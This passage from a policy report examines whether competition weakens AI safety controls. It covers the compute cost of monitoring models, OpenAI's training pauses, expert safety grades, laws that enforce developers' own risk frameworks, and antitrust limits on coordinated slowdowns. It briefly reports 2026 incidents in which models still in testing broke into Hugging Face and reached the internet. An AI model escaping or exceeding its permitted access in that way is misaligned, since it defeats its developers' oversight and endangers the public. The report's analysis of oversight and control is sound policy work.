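None of this shows whether competition had kept the controls too weak before the incidents. OpenAI's limited monitoring is consistent with a company saving money, hurrying or misjudging which work was dangerous. Telling these explanations apart would require internal records of what OpenAI's staff proposed, what it would have cost and why managers said no. A comparison with a similar developer that faces no rivals would also help, but there isn't one.

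### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, although the share varies widely. At that rate, a developer that monitors everything and has a fixed amount of computing power can do about 83 per cent as much work as it could without monitoring. A rival with the same computers and no monitoring would finish in ten months what takes that developer a year. The disadvantage is smaller if the developer monitors only some of its work or can buy more computers.

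Monitoring AI models is a much larger burden than most of the controls in the earlier cases because it slows the development of the product itself. In the cost model, d could be high if customers or investors reward whoever is first.

The company also says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays", but does not say how much it spent. The two announced pauses lasted about 25 days in total and covered only part of its work. In Gan's illustrative 18-month race, 25 days is less than 5 per cent of the total, while the common rule in that model makes the race almost four times as long. OpenAI's restraint was unusual for a competitive industry but small compared with what is prescribed in the more pessimistic models. Delaying its largest planned training run may have been the greater sacrifice. The run was still on hold in August, and OpenAI did not say how long the delay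 would last.

### Do the leaders have better controls?

If competition harms safety mainly by making companies desperate to catch up, followers should have weaker controls than leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* allows a rough comparison. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers grades in the D range.

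The pattern resembles the one in self-driving cars, where Waymo had both the longest lead and the best record. One possible explanation is that leading developers have more money and more large business customers who ask about safety. Another is that the index gives credit for publishing policies and test results, so a company that had good controls but published little would score badly. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its grades predate the incidents of 2026, which happened at two of the highest-rated companies. The grades could still be right, because a company that monitors its models closely will discover more failures than one that doesn't.

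The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats competitive pressure as a reason for developers to cut testing and other safeguards to release models sooner. Many experts share this view, which agrees with what Anthropic says about its own incentives. But the report surveys existing research and does not measure how a developer's spending changes when it gains or loses a rival.

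### Laws that enforce the companies' own rules

California, New York and the European Union have begun to turn some voluntary practices into common rules. According to Anthropic, all three require advanced AI developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for these rules.

These laws share a weakness with the stock-market access rule, which required brokers to set limits but let them choose the level. AI developers must have a framework, but they write most of it themselves. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This gives developers some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. And $1 million is very little compared with the billions of dollars such a company spends on computing or the harm from a serious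 failure.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal commitments in documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic says this keeps its main policy focused on the most important risks. The separation may also reduce the company's legal exposure if it misses a voluntary goal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match the laws in California and Europe, and OpenAI says that some of its internal practices go beyond what those laws require.

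The legal document covers "harmful manipulation", a risk close to persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its voluntary framework in 2025. A shared rule can therefore keep a risk on a company's list after the company has dropped a similar one from its own policy. OpenAI might have continued to manage that risk anyway, but the law requires it to explain how.

The rules may be least effective before a model is released, which is when the 2026 failures began. OpenAI applies the risk processes in its legal framework to released models, but only sometimes to models used inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face and reached the internet in September were still in testing or training. OpenAI now argues that this stage needs especially tight control because the models have not finished their safety training and can take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. One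 of its research projects had 10,000 AI agents working together.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Leading developers have said they would like to slow down together. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Axios reported that all the leading companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their position resembles that of the trading firms that wanted regulators to set a common standard, and it invites the same suspicion that some of them hope to raise their rivals' costs.

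An agreement among the companies themselves could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If AI developers agreed to stop training for three months, a court might reject their safety argument too, since they would be agreeing to offer customers less. A shared safety test or a system for exchanging warnings would be easier to defend.

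Antitrust law can also protect safeguards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. In Tsoy's model, AI companies would earn more if they agreed to spend less on safety, so exempting all "safety agreements" from antitrust law could allow agreements that reduce safety spending.

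Companies are free to jointly ask the government for a common rule, and OpenAI has started to do so. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI called for consistent rules on transparency and for government measures that would change developers' incentives and help them monitor one another and coordinate. It promised to make specific proposals on pacing later. A government rule would remove most of the antitrust problem and would also bind developers that never signed the letter, at least in the countries that adopted it.
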